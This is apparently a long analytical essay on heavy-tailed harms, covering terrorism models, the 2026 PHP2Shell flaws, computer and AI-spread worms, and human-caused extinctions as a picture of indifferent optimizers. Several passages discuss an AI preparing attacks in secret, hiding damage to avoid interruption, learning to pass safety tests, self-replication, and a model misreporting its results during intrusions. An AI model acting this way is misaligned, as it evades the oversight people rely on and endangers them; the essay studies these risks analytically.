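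If break-ups stop, the units merge until a single one holds all the strength, and the power law disappears. Suppose the total strength, N, is 10,000. With rare break-ups there are about 6,100 units, and if each attacks once, they cause 10,000 casualties, an average of 1.6 per attack. After a complete merger, one attack causes all 10,000. The expected harm is the same, but instead of thousands of chances to learn from small attacks, defenders get only one, after the large attack is over.

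These models describe learning poorly, though, because a unit that breaks up can form again and repeat the same attack with the same success. Clauset and Wiegel also acknowledge that nobody has systematically tested the models' assumptions, including the assumption that the deadliness of a cell's attacks is proportional to the cell's size.

### Planning time and the risk of discovery

In their 2007 terrorism study, Clauset and colleagues offered another explanation, which Clauset and Wiegel summarise. The longer terrorists plan, the more people they could kill, but the more likely the authorities are to stop them first. Both effects are roughly exponential, and together they produce a power law.

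Suppose that a plot's potential toll doubles every month, that the authorities stop 62% of the remaining plots each month, and that plotters are equally likely to choose any length of preparation. Each extra month then makes attacks twice as deadly and 0.38 times as common, so the tail exponent is

−ln 0.38 / ln 2 = 1.4

If AI helped plotters prepare twice as fast, the potential toll would quadruple every month. If the authorities still discovered plots at the same rate, the exponent would fall to 0.7, about as low as for wars. If they discovered no plots, the exponent would be zero, and large attacks would be as common as small ones, up to whatever other limit applied. In this model, large attacks are rarer than small ones only because defenders find plots in advance, so the model also applies to an attacker who plans to act just once.

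### What experience does for attackers

If defenders learn from a group's attacks faster than the group does, its later attacks should kill fewer people. Clauset and Gleditsch (2012), in *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations*, studied how attacks change with experience in records of 910 groups from 1968 to 2008. The median time to the next attack was 124 days after a group's first attack, 35 days after its twelfth, and 21 days after its twenty-fifth.

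Deaths per attack hardly changed as groups gained experience. A group's first deadly attack killed 6.7 people on average, while deadly attacks by groups with more than 100 previous attacks killed 5.1. The correlation between experience and severity was not statistically significant. Larger groups' attacks were also not significantly deadlier once Clauset and Gleditsch allowed for how many attacks the groups carried out and how quickly. This counts against the merging models in their existing form, which imply that a small group cannot carry out a very large attack.

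Clauset and Gleditsch attribute the acceleration to recruitment. An attack attracts new members, who form more cells, and the cells plan their attacks in parallel. Each attack takes as long to prepare as before, but the group attacks more often. In their fitted curve, the gap between attacks shrinks in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of attacks so far. The median gaps shrink more slowly, closer to 1/√k, partly because the data cannot show gaps of less than a day. Some of the decline may also be a selection effect, since groups that attack rapidly from the start are more likely to reach a twenty-fifth attack.

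In *Patterns in escalations in insurgent and terrorist activity* (2011), Neil Johnson and colleagues found similar acceleration in Iraq and Afghanistan. They explained it as a race in which insurgents and the army both keep adapting, and the insurgents attack more often the further ahead they are. If their lead grew by the same amount with every attack, the time between attacks would fall from 100 days at the start to one day by the hundredth attack. If the lead rose and fell at random, its typical size would grow only as the square root of the number of attacks, and the time between attacks would fall to about ten days. If the army kept pace, it would stay at 100 days. Clauset and Gleditsch object that nobody can observe this lead, whereas researchers can at least estimate a group's size.

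None of this suggests that defenders usually make a group's attacks less severe as it gains experience. Severity may stay flat because both sides learn at the same speed, or because neither learns much. This is consistent with the evidence from hijackings, because defenders can block one method without lowering a group's average toll.

If labour limits how often groups attack, AI could remove that limit. Clauset and Gleditsch thought even cyberattacks would be hard to mass-produce "without advances in general artificial intelligence". With a tail exponent of 1.4, a hundred times as many attacks would typically make the largest one about 27 times as deadly, even if attacks became no deadlier on average.

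### An AI that acts once and an AI that fails first

Defenders can cut off the tail by adapting only if attacks come one after another, the early ones leave people able to respond, and defenders then learn faster than attackers.

An AI that prepared in secret and acted once would give defenders no earlier attacks of its own to learn from. It could also launch many attacks at the same moment, so that defenders could not use what they learned from one to stop another. The September 11 hijackers tried to do this, but the passengers of Flight 93 had time to learn about the other hijackings, partly because their own plane took off late. Whether people could respond afterwards would depend on what the attack destroyed. If it disabled communications and hospitals as well as killing people, the survivors might know what had happened and still be unable to prevent further harm. The AI could also learn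 faster than defenders, because it could study earlier attacks by others and rehearse in simulations while defenders learned nothing about its plan.

Defenders can also study other people's attacks and rehearse, and they may discover an AI's preparations for an attack. A plan that needs laboratories, money or human helpers gives them more to discover than one that runs entirely on computers the AI already controls.

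An AI that failed visibly first would meet the conditions much better. Its early attempts would come one after another, and because they failed, people would still be able to respond. It is less clear that defenders would learn the right lesson. Suppose 100 AI systems have a harmful aim and a test catches 90 of them. If retraining removes the aim from all 90, ten dangerous systems are left. If it removes the aim from only 45 and teaches the other 45 to pass the test, 55 are left, and the test no longer detects any of them. These numbers are invented, but they show why a falling count of visible failures can be a poor measure of safety. Developers would also have to find the cause of the failures before they released a more capable system.

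A person who attacks with AI's help faces much the same defenders as other attackers, and will often leave evidence those defenders can learn from. An optimizer that is indifferent to harm has no inherent reason to hide the damage it does, so its early damage may be easy to see. But if it expects people to interrupt its work once they notice the damage, it has a reason to hide it.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

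Defenders recently had to respond quickly to two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. The flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, could let an outsider run commands on a server without logging in. Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell* that, according to OpenAI, advanced AI had found the problem before attackers did.

An outside audit had already found one of the flaws in 2024, according to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. PHP's security team could not agree on a fix, because the options risked breaking existing programs or creating new weaknesses, and nobody knew how to use the flaw to take over a server. The work stalled repeatedly until August 2026, when AI companies reviewed the code and showed how serious the problem was. The earlier delay came from human disagreement and a shortage of expert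 time.

PHP released emergency patches for the PHP2Shell flaw on 21 October, but attackers had first tried to exploit it on 17 October, Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. The security company CrowdSec, citing its own data in *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026), says it switched on a filter 3 hours and 47 minutes before the patches came out. The filter blocked a malicious request 24 minutes later. Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts by 22 October, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked.

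Some attacks then succeeded. On 24 October attackers ran 35 commands on decoy servers belonging to the researcher Adel Karimi, who warned that the servers' settings made the attack easier. Two days later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that attackers were using both flaws and gave federal agencies until 29 October to fix them. *PHP2Shell flaws exploited* (Constantin, 2026) also reports a claim by the security company Dream that attackers had taken over 25 servers, some with links to the US government. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) gives the figure as 24 firewalls for what appears to be the same campaign.

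The widely feared mass exploitation of the PHP2Shell flaws had not appeared by 26 October. CrowdSec had seen requests from 1,187 internet addresses in five days, with a steady 130 or so new ones a day towards the end. The next day Alspach (2026), in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*, still found no sign of it, and reported that the security company Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn its claim that the flaws were used in a break-in at a European government agency. On 23 November, Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, described another flaw that reopened the same line of attack. In December, security specialists were still debating whether the response had been an overreaction, a question Irei (2026) took up in *PHP2Shell postmortem*.

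Many servers were still running outdated versions of PHP on 22 October, yet officials knew of no successful attack, so fast patching was probably not the main reason damage was limited in the first days. CrowdSec attributes the limited damage to a lack of public attack code that worked reliably on an ordinary PHP server. The difficulty of exploiting the flaw gave defenders time to install patches and filters. If the flaw had been easier to exploit, the same response might have come too late for many sites.

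### Whether AI favours attack or defence

Developers have access to their code before attackers do, so they can have AI search it for flaws before release, and one correction can protect every user who installs it. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, and the defenders' AI finds 90 of them first. If an attacker's AI independently finds 90% of the rest, the attacker has nine flaws to use. If the defenders find 99, the attacker can expect to have about one. An attacker using the same AI as the defenders may do worse, because it will tend to find flaws they have already fixed.

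AI can also help defenders rule out some attacks in advance by writing machine-checkable proofs that a program has a particular security property. People can write such proofs themselves, but verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. Defenders can prove a property before attackers reveal their methods, so a proof can stop even the first attack of a given kind. But it covers only the property proved, so a proof that a program cannot crash with a memory error offers no protection against a stolen password.

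Attackers could have the advantage because one remaining flaw may be enough for them, and a patch helps only those who install it. Publishing a patch also shows attackers what was wrong, and AI can help them turn that information into an attack before slower users update. Justin Timothy of GuidePoint Security told Alspach that large organisations patch immediately, while small and medium-sized businesses without a security budget would suffer most. An attacker whose AI is more capable than the defenders' may also find the flaws the defenders missed.

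AI seems likely to help defenders more than attackers when software owners have good models and update quickly, and to help attackers more when nobody maintains the software. This could change whenever attackers get a better model than defenders are using.

Results from software carry over poorly to biological attacks. A company can send a patch to millions of machines in a day, but the first Covid-19 vaccines were authorised about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, and took much longer to reach most of the world. AI might cut vaccine design to hours, but trials, manufacturing and distribution could still take months, during which a disease could keep spreading.

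## Self-spreading computer worms as a precedent

A computer worm is a program that spreads much like a disease, copying itself from one machine to another without anyone's help. Once someone releases it, the damage no longer depends on how many attacks that person has time to carry out, and it may not depend on what the person wanted. In January 2003, a worm called Slammer infected about 75,000 computers in ten minutes. Someone who broke into ten computers a day would need about 20 years to reach that many. Slammer contained no instructions to do damage, yet it led to cancelled flights and disrupted an emergency call centre.

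### How fast a worm can spread

The simplest model of a worm's growth is the logistic equation

dI/dt = bI(1 − I/N)

where I is the number of infected machines, N is the number that the worm is able to infect, and b is the rate at which each infected machine infects others at the start. The bracket is the share of vulnerable machines that do not yet have the worm. It is close to 1 at first, so the number of infections doubles every (ln 2)/b. Later, most attempts reach machines that already have the worm, and growth slows to a stop. Starting from one machine, the solution is

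I(t) = N / (1 + (N − 1)e^(−bt))

*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports a measured doubling time of 8.5 seconds, so b is about 0.082 per second. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), by the same team, reports a count of at least 75,000 infected machines. With these numbers, the model predicts that half of the vulnerable machines are infected after 138 seconds and 90% after 165 seconds.

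Slammer followed the model closely at first, but then its growth slowed because its copies were competing for bandwidth. Early on, each infected machine sent the worm to about 4,000 random internet addresses a second. At that rate, 75,000 machines would have made 300 million attempts a second, but the total levelled off at a little over 55 million. The worm still reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Many network operators blocked its traffic within an hour, which eased the congestion but came too late to protect most vulnerable machines. Microsoft had released a patch about six months earlier.

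If people disconnect or repair infected machines at a rate r, the equation gains a term, −rI, and the worm dies out only if r is greater than b. To stop Slammer, they would have had to disconnect or repair each machine within about 12 seconds of infection, on average. Code Red, which infected more than 359,000 machines in July 2001, doubled every 37 minutes. In the model, it takes about 13 hours to spread from one machine to 90% of the vulnerable machines, which is long enough for people to respond. Slammer spread far faster but infected fewer machines, because speed does not increase the number of vulnerable machines.

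The number of machines that share a flaw affects how fast a worm spreads as well as how far. Slammer tried random addresses from about 4.3 billion possibilities, so each attempt had about a 1 in 57,000 chance of finding one of the 75,000 vulnerable machines. At 4,000 attempts a second from each infected machine, the number of infections would double about every 10 seconds, which is close to the measured rate. If half as many machines had run the vulnerable software, the worm would have spread half as fast and infected half as many.

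Slammer was not the work of an optimizing adversary. The slides *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* report no sign that it started from a prepared list of targets. Moore and colleagues also found two programming mistakes that limited which addresses each copy could reach, though different copies reached different ones. SpaceDaily quoted Nicholas Weaver, one of the researchers, as saying that a slightly larger version could have erased the hard drives of infected machines. Slammer's toll is therefore weak evidence of the most harm that a worm with the same reach could have done.

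### Five worms and what stopped them

Later worms spread more slowly than Slammer, but some did much more damage.

| Worm | Spread | Damage | What stopped or limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris (1988) | perhaps 6,000 computers | $100,000 to $10 million | Programmers shared fixes within days |
| Slammer (2003) | at least 75,000 computers | network outages; no reliable total | Congestion, then a lack of new machines to infect |
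| Conficker (2008) | roughly 9 to 15 million computers | no reliable total | Patches, and a coalition that cut off its operators' instructions |
| WannaCry (May 2017) | more than 200,000 computers | about $4 billion | A researcher triggered a kill switch |
| NotPetya (June 2017) | Ukrainian organisations and many multinationals | about $10 billion | Companies shut down their networks and rebuilt them |

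Most of these numbers are rough. The figure of 6,000 for the Morris worm came from guessing that the internet had 60,000 computers and that a tenth were infected. The highest estimate of its cost is 100 times the lowest. The $4 billion figure for WannaCry appears in a case study of NotPetya by Columbia SIPA (2022), but other estimates are in the hundreds of millions. The totals depend on whether they include lost sales, staff time and delayed orders as well as repairs.

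Robert Morris, the graduate student who released the 1988 worm, apparently did not mean to disable anything, but his program infected the same machines repeatedly until they slowed to a halt. By contrast, Conficker's operators gained control of millions of computers and used them for little more than spam and fake security software.

WannaCry spread to up to 10,000 computers an hour and hit Britain's National Health Service. Its code checked whether a web address existed, and it stopped spreading when the security researcher Marcus Hutchins registered that address on the first day. Columbia SIPA reports that, despite the publicity, millions of systems still lacked the patch for the flaw it had exploited. NotPetya exploited the same flaw the next month.

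### NotPetya

Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, released NotPetya on 27 June 2017 to paralyse Ukrainian banks, companies and government offices. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) calls it the most damaging cyberattack in history. The attackers got in through an accounting program that most companies in Ukraine used for their taxes. NotPetya encrypted files and demanded a ransom, but its makers had not designed it to track the decryption codes, so payment could not recover the data.

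Multinationals with Ukrainian subsidiaries used the same accounting program, and their internal networks carried NotPetya to the rest of the world. Patched computers were not always safe, because NotPetya could spread to them from an unpatched one on the same network. It even reached the Russian state oil company Rosneft. The GRU had chosen the accounting program as the entry point, but a foreign company's risk depended largely on whether it did business in Ukraine and how closely its offices' networks were connected.

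NotPetya disrupted 17 of the 76 ports run by the shipping company Maersk, according to a Longreads summary of an account by the journalist Andy Greenberg. Maersk took ten days to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, but it kept about 80% of its usual volume moving by working manually. The drug company Merck could not fill orders for some vaccines, and hospitals lost a transcription service run by the software company Nuance. The advertising group WPP lost only about $15 million, partly because its systems were not fully integrated.

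Crosignani and colleagues found eight listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia that reported direct losses, totaling $1.8 billion. Merck lost the most, $670 million. To estimate the effect on other firms, they identified 233 customers of these companies and compared them with non-customers of similar size in the same country and industry. After the attack, the customers' annual operating profits fell by 1.3% of their assets relative to the comparison group. That drop was about a quarter of what a typical firm earned, and it implies a loss of $7.3 billion, four times the direct damage.

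The 1.3% estimate for customers has a standard error of 0.6%, so the true effect could plausibly be as small as a tenth of the estimate or almost twice as large. The $10 billion in the table is a US government estimate of total damage, and $1.8 billion and $7.3 billion add up to nearly that amount only by coincidence. The study leaves out Ukraine, the intended target, as well as private firms, hospitals and government agencies.

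Crosignani and colleagues found no measurable loss of profit among customers with at least five suppliers in the same industry as the stricken company. They also found no significant effect on the stricken companies' own suppliers or on their customers' customers. The losses therefore spread well beyond the infected networks, but only to direct customers, and mainly to those that could not easily buy from someone else.

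### The tail of cyber losses

Losses from cyber incidents in general have a heavy tail. In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2010) found that the number of people whose personal data was lost per incident had a tail exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1, which was the same for different types and sizes of organisation. With this exponent, total losses over a period twice as long are typically about 2.7 times as large, even if incidents become no more frequent.

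Estimates of financial losses are less consistent. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites tail exponents of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses, which imply an infinite mean. But Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz found a finite mean loss in complaints to the French gendarmerie (*Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, 2022). Police complaints and press reports of large corporate losses probably cover different mixes of events.

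Financial losses from malicious cyber incidents do not clearly have a heavier tail than losses from negligence. *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) compared the two in two databases, using a tail exponent that is lower when the tail is heavier. In one database, negligence had the heavier tail, with an exponent of 0.64 compared with 0.90 for malice. In the other, malice had the heavier tail, with 0.97 compared with 1.15 for negligence. Each estimate rests on fewer than 100 large losses, and the margins of error overlap in both databases. Eling and colleagues suggest that a careless mistake can expose data throughout a system, while an attacker usually wants a particular part of it.

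Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2022), in *The drivers of cyber risk*, studied the costs of 3,705 incidents in the United States. The average cost was $10.4 million, almost 90 times the median of $117,000. Malicious incidents cost 66% less than others on average, after controlling for firm size and incident type. Among the costliest 0.5%, however, malice was associated with higher costs. Aldasoro and colleagues infer that most attackers fail before doing much harm, but that a successful one can do a great deal. This fits the idea that choosing a target matters most in the tail, though the costliest 0.5% is only about 19 incidents.

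Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used a language model to find more than 150 events that each hit many organisations at once in insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. They found a power law plausible, with events ten times as large being five to seven times less likely (a tail exponent of 0.70 to 0.85). They expect an event 100 times as large as the biggest in those five years about once every 206 years, and estimate that it would cost $100 billion to $250 billion. The forecast extrapolates far beyond the data and uses the number of victims as a stand-in for losses.

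One of the four largest events in those claims was a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, not an attack. In July 2024 it disabled about 8.5 million computers, roughly as many as Conficker infected by the lower estimates. Each reached so many machines because those machines ran the same software.

Most of these exponents are well below the 1.4 for deaths in terrorist attacks. But they describe financial losses or exposed records, and an incident that exposes ten times as many records does not kill ten times as many people. Nobody can estimate a casualty tail from them without knowing how often a digital failure kills someone.

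### Worms in shared software packages

The worms of 2025 and 2026 have mostly spread through packages of ready-made code that programmers use in their own software. In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud infected more than 500 packages on npm, a public library of such code. It stole developers' passwords and access keys, and spread to other packages those developers maintained. A larger wave followed in November.

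Trent (2026) argued in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* that such worms had become ordinary by October 2026. One stolen account could lead to hundreds of infected packages within hours, with no further work by the attacker. In July CrowdStrike found a worm that could destroy files on developers' systems, according to Antipov (2026) in *Атака, которая выглядит как обычная работа ИИ-агента* ("An attack that looks like an AI agent's ordinary work"). Woollacott (2026) reported in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* that a version of Shai-Hulud that researchers had already documented reappeared in September, after 111 days, in four new package releases. Defenders may therefore fail to keep out a worm they have seen before.

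Reports of the ChainDrop worm in August 2026 show how hard it is to measure a worm's reach. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reported more than 400 infected packages, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* reported three times as many on the same day. The two billion figure is the packages' normal number of monthly installs, not the number of infected computers. Many of those installs are automatic repeats, and many would have fetched a clean version. The figure shows how many systems depend on the same code, and so how far a worm might spread if nobody removed it.

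### Worms and intrusions that use AI

Worms can also spread through language models. *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) showed in a laboratory that a message could make an AI email assistant leak private data and pass the message on to other assistants. *Agent Smith* (Gu and colleagues, 2024) simulated up to a million AI agents that exchanged messages in random pairs. A harmful image given to one agent spread to almost all of them, with no further action by the attacker.

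All the agents in that simulation ran the same model, which made the spread much easier. Real agents are more varied, but perhaps not by much. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies' models account for more than 80% of deployments. If a flaw affected only one company's model, and agents contacted one another at random, the logistic model would apply with N equal to the number of agents running that company's model. The other agents would escape infection and also slow the spread.

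A more capable AI might also copy itself deliberately. The UK AI Security Institute runs simplified tests of the skills this requires, and the best models' success rate rose from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Passing such tests is easier than surviving on real networks whose owners are trying to remove the AI.

So far, attackers have mainly used AI to do more of the work in ordinary intrusions. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group used its model Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and people made only a handful of decisions in each operation. If human labour was the group's main constraint, the same people could run five to ten times as many operations this way. Claude sometimes reported finding passwords that did not work.

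Amazon described a cruder campaign in February 2026. An attacker with limited skills had used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries within about five weeks. The attacker tended to give up on well-defended targets and move on to easier ones. In this case AI increased the number of victims more than the difficulty of the targets.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated the effect of AI on nine kinds of cyberattack. Their models multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage per success. Murray and colleagues found that AI available at the time increased the expected harm in seven of the nine, and that no single factor was responsible. Because the factors are multiplied, the expected harm would be about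 five times as large if AI raised each one by half. They advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, which come from the judgements of experts and of language models simulating experts.

AI could make worms more common by finding the flaws they need. WannaCry and NotPetya both relied on a tool that the US National Security Agency developed and hackers leaked. Trout and colleagues note that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser by itself. Many more attackers could therefore gain a capability that once required a government agency, but AI can also alert defenders first, as it did with the PHP flaws of October 2026.

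### Why worms have killed so few people

WannaCry is the clearest test of whether a worm can kill, because it disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients a day that week, but *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur and colleagues, 2019) found no difference in deaths. A week of data could easily miss a small increase. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) looked at ransomware in general, which usually does not spread by itself, and estimated that attacks on US hospitals killed 42 to 67 older and disabled patients between 2016 and 2021. Digital attacks can kill people without anyone noticing at the time, but the estimated deaths are very few compared with the millions of machines that worms have infected.

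Few worms were designed to do as much damage as possible. Slammer and the Morris worm had no destructive instructions, and Conficker's operators wanted money. Extortionists also have a reason to limit the damage, because they need victims who can still pay. An AI that aimed to cause harm would have no such reason to hold back, and would be unlikely to include a kill switch that a stranger could find.

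Repair limits the harm more reliably, because people can wipe an infected computer and restore its files. Maersk needed some luck to do this, because NotPetya had destroyed almost every copy of the data that controlled access to the company's network. The only surviving copy was on a computer in Ghana that a power cut had taken offline. Meanwhile, staff kept most goods moving by hand. A worm that also destroyed backups, or struck services that people could no longer run manually, would do more lasting harm.

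Physical machinery is also less uniform than office software. Stuxnet, a worm that researchers discovered in 2010, infected about 100,000 computers but is known to have done physical damage at only one site, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, where it destroyed perhaps 1,000 centrifuges. Its makers had designed it for that plant's equipment. A person wanting to damage a thousand different power stations would have to study each one. An AI might do much of that work automatically, which would weaken this limit, though operators could still disconnect equipment or control it by hand.

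Slammer disrupted services because its copies used up bandwidth that other people needed. An indifferent optimizer, such as an AI that copied itself to get more computing power, could cause similar harm without targeting anyone. It would have a reason to keep computers and power stations running, at least the ones it used. The number of deaths would depend on which services it displaced and how long they stayed down, which can't be inferred from the number of machines it had reached.

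## Harm without malice: the species humans have driven extinct

People have acted as indifferent optimizers toward other species, harming them much as Slammer disrupted other traffic. They take animals, land and water for their own purposes, and hundreds of species have died out as a result, though hardly anyone wanted that.

### Three extinctions

In the early nineteenth century North America had billions of passenger pigeons, which nested in enormous colonies. Once railways and the telegraph spread across the country, professional hunters could find out where a colony was nesting, travel there and ship the birds to city markets. They wanted cheap meat to sell. The great colonies were gone by the end of the 1880s, and hunters shot the last wild birds around 1900. The last captive bird, Martha, died at the Cincinnati Zoo on 1 September 1914.

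The profit motive often spares the last members of a species. Suppose a day's hunting costs c, each animal sells for p, and a hunter can catch a fraction q of the N animals within reach. Hunting pays only while pqN is greater than c, so it stops when N falls to

c / (pq)

Hunting a scattered species usually stops being profitable while enough animals remain to breed. But passenger pigeons gathered in huge colonies, so hunting those that remained was still profitable long after the total population had collapsed. When it stopped being profitable, the hunters found other work and left some small flocks behind. Each pair usually laid a single egg, however, and the species seems to have needed large colonies to breed successfully, perhaps because predators could eat only a small part of a large one. The remaining flocks died out without hunters having to kill every bird.

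Few people saw the danger in time. In 1857 a committee of the Ohio senate concluded that the passenger pigeon needed no protection because it was so prolific. Michigan's legislature considered a ten-year ban on killing pigeons in 1897, when there were hardly any left. Individual hunters also gained nothing by sparing birds, because other hunters would shoot them.

Lyall's wren, a tiny flightless bird, survived into the 1890s only on Stephens Island, an island of about 1.5 square kilometres off New Zealand. The government built a lighthouse there to prevent shipwrecks, and cats arrived with the people who came to build and run it. The cats went wild, and within a few years the wren was extinct. Ornithologists learned that the species existed from specimens a cat had caught, so nobody knew it needed protection until cats were already killing it. The cats had plenty of other prey, so they did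 not go hungry as the wrens ran out.

Some introductions were deliberate. People in French Polynesia released a predatory snail to control another introduced snail that was eating their crops, but the predator also ate the native tree snails. *Extinction accounts* reports that 52% of the species in one family of tree snails died out within ten years, the fastest such loss known.

The Xerces blue butterfly lived on the sand dunes of San Francisco. As the city grew, builders covered the dunes with streets and houses, and nobody has seen it since the early 1940s. Each building plot removed only a little of the butterfly's habitat, so no single decision caused the extinction. The United States had no general law to protect endangered insects until 1973.

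Knowing that a species is in danger is not always enough to save it. In the early 1940s the National Audubon Society campaigned to save a Louisiana forest that held the last known ivory-billed woodpeckers in the United States. The lumber company that held the logging rights refused to give them up and cut down the trees. The last widely accepted sighting of the bird was in that forest in 1944.

### Predators that do not need their prey

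A predator that depends on one kind of prey usually goes hungry when the prey becomes scarce, which gives the prey a chance to recover. Pigeon hunters were not dependent in this way because they could take other jobs, and the builders of San Francisco did not need the butterfly.

*The unique ecology of human predators* (Darimont et al., 2015) compared 2,125 estimates of the share of a prey population that hunters, fishers and other predators kill each year. People killed adult animals at median rates up to 14 times those of other predators, and killed marine fish and land carnivores especially heavily. Losing adults does more damage than losing the same number of young, because adults are the ones that breed. Darimont and colleagues concluded that human predation is unsustainable unless managers restrain it.

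A predator's dependence on its prey restrains it in the same way that an AI's dependence on people does in Mohseni's model.

### How many species people have lost

Wiens and Saban (2025), in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, used the Red List, the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) database of species assessments. It listed 989 of 163,022 assessed species as extinct or extinct in the wild, or 0.6% in about 500 years. They also counted 102 extinct genera (groups of closely related species), or 0.45% of those assessed. Birds and mammals accounted for more than half of the lost genera, but under 2% of bird and mammal genera were lost.

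Other researchers compare the speed of these losses with the background rate, the rate at which species died out before people had much influence. Ceballos, Ehrlich and colleagues (2015), in *Accelerated modern human–induced species losses*, took a background rate of 2 extinctions per 10,000 species per century from mammal fossils. This was twice the highest earlier estimate, so it made modern losses look less exceptional. For the 39,223 vertebrates that the IUCN had assessed, it predicts

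39,223 × (2 / 10,000) × 1.14 centuries = 9

extinctions between 1900 and 2014. The Red List recorded 198, which is 22 times as many. Adding species that were extinct in the wild or possibly extinct raised the count to 477, or 53 times the background rate.

At 53 times the background rate, only about 1.1% of vertebrate species are lost per century. Palaeontologists commonly define a mass extinction as the loss of at least 75% of species, which would take about 13,000 years at that rate. *Forty years later*, a review of the five great extinctions in the fossil record, ranks the current loss as perhaps the second fastest in half a billion years but describes the total so far as still very small. Wiens and Saban add that rates measured over centuries tend to come out higher than rates measured over millions of years, so the comparison with fossils may exaggerate the difference.

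The Red List may also miss most extinctions. It covers nearly all birds and mammals but only a tiny fraction of invertebrates. Cowie, Bouchet and Fontaine (2022), in *The Sixth Mass Extinction*, extrapolated from molluscs, whose shells remain as evidence after the animals die. They estimated that 7.5% to 13% of all known species, or 150,000 to 260,000, may have died out since about 1500. The Red List then listed 882 extinctions, 0.04% of known species. Cowie and colleagues call their extrapolation bold, and *A review of recent and future marine extinctions* notes that its upper end may be too high.

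Part of this gap comes from the denominator. Dividing recorded extinctions by all known species counts every unassessed species as a survivor. Dividing by assessed species avoids this, but it can overstate the extinction rate if assessors look first at species they believe are gone. Wiens and Saban found 32 insect genera whose only species on the Red List was extinct, although other species in the genus were alive. So 0.6% could be too low for snails and too high for insects.

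### Whether extinctions have slowed

Ceballos, Ehrlich and Raven (2020), in *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation*, argued that extinctions were certain to accelerate because the human population and its consumption were still growing. Wiens and Saban, however, found that losses of genera were highest in the 1870s, 1890s and 1900s and have declined since. In a separate study of 912 extinct species, they again found that extinctions peaked about a century ago, then declined among plants, land vertebrates and arthropods (the group that includes insects), according to Stolte (2025), in *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*.

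They suggest three reasons for the slowdown in genus extinctions. Conservation has saved some birds and mammals, many of the most vulnerable genera had already died out, and the IUCN may be slow to list recent extinctions. A delay in listing cannot explain much of a decline that has lasted a hundred years. The second reason is not reassuring, since it means that extinctions became rarer partly because fewer vulnerable genera were left.

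Ceballos and Ehrlich replied in Science News' *A sixth mass extinction?* that shrinking populations matter more than whether a species' last individual is still alive. Wiens told the magazine that climate change could still eliminate 30% or 40% of species within a century.

Invasive species caused most of the recorded extinctions on islands, while the main threat today is habitat destruction on the mainland. Saban called past extinctions "weak and unreliable predictors" of the current risk to any given group. Past frequencies may be a reasonable guide to harm from earthquakes, as premise 1 holds, but they are a poor guide to harm from indifferent agents, because their goals and methods can change within a century.

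### Which species died out

Most species have survived human expansion, and the losses have been concentrated on islands. Wiens and Saban found that 76% of the extinct genera lived only on islands, compared with about 20% of plant and animal species. If the share of all genera that live only on islands is also about 20%, an island genus was about 13 times as likely to die out as a mainland one. About 80% of the extinct genera contained only one species. A single lighthouse can lead to the extinction of a species confined to one island, but no one project affects every population of a species spread over a continent.

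Slow breeders are also vulnerable. Suppose a large animal's population can grow by at most 3% a year, and hunters kill 3.5%. The population shrinks by about 0.5% a year and takes about 140 years to halve, which is too slow for any hunter to notice. At that rate, a million animals become a thousand in about 1,400 years. A species that could grow by 30% a year would easily withstand the same hunting. This helps explain why so many of the largest mammals died out after people arrived on their continents, though changes in climate probably contributed.

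### Removing the last individual on purpose

Eradication campaigns try to wipe out a species deliberately, whereas the pigeon hunters did it by accident. The World Health Organization intensified its campaign against smallpox in 1967, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Health workers had to search for outbreaks village by village and vaccinate the people around each patient. Smallpox was an unusually easy target because it caused a visible rash, had an effective vaccine and had no animal carriers. Earlier campaigns to eradicate yellow fever, yaws and malaria worldwide failed.

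People have become good at removing the animals they introduced to islands. *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication* (Spatz, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) covers 1,550 attempts on 998 islands since 1872. Of the 1,227 that were complete and had no later reinvasion, 88% succeeded. The rate was also 88% for rats, but 73% for mice and 82% on islands where people live. The animals came back in another 167 cases, and counting those as failures lowers the overall success rate to 78%. Spatz and colleagues also warn that failures often go unreported.

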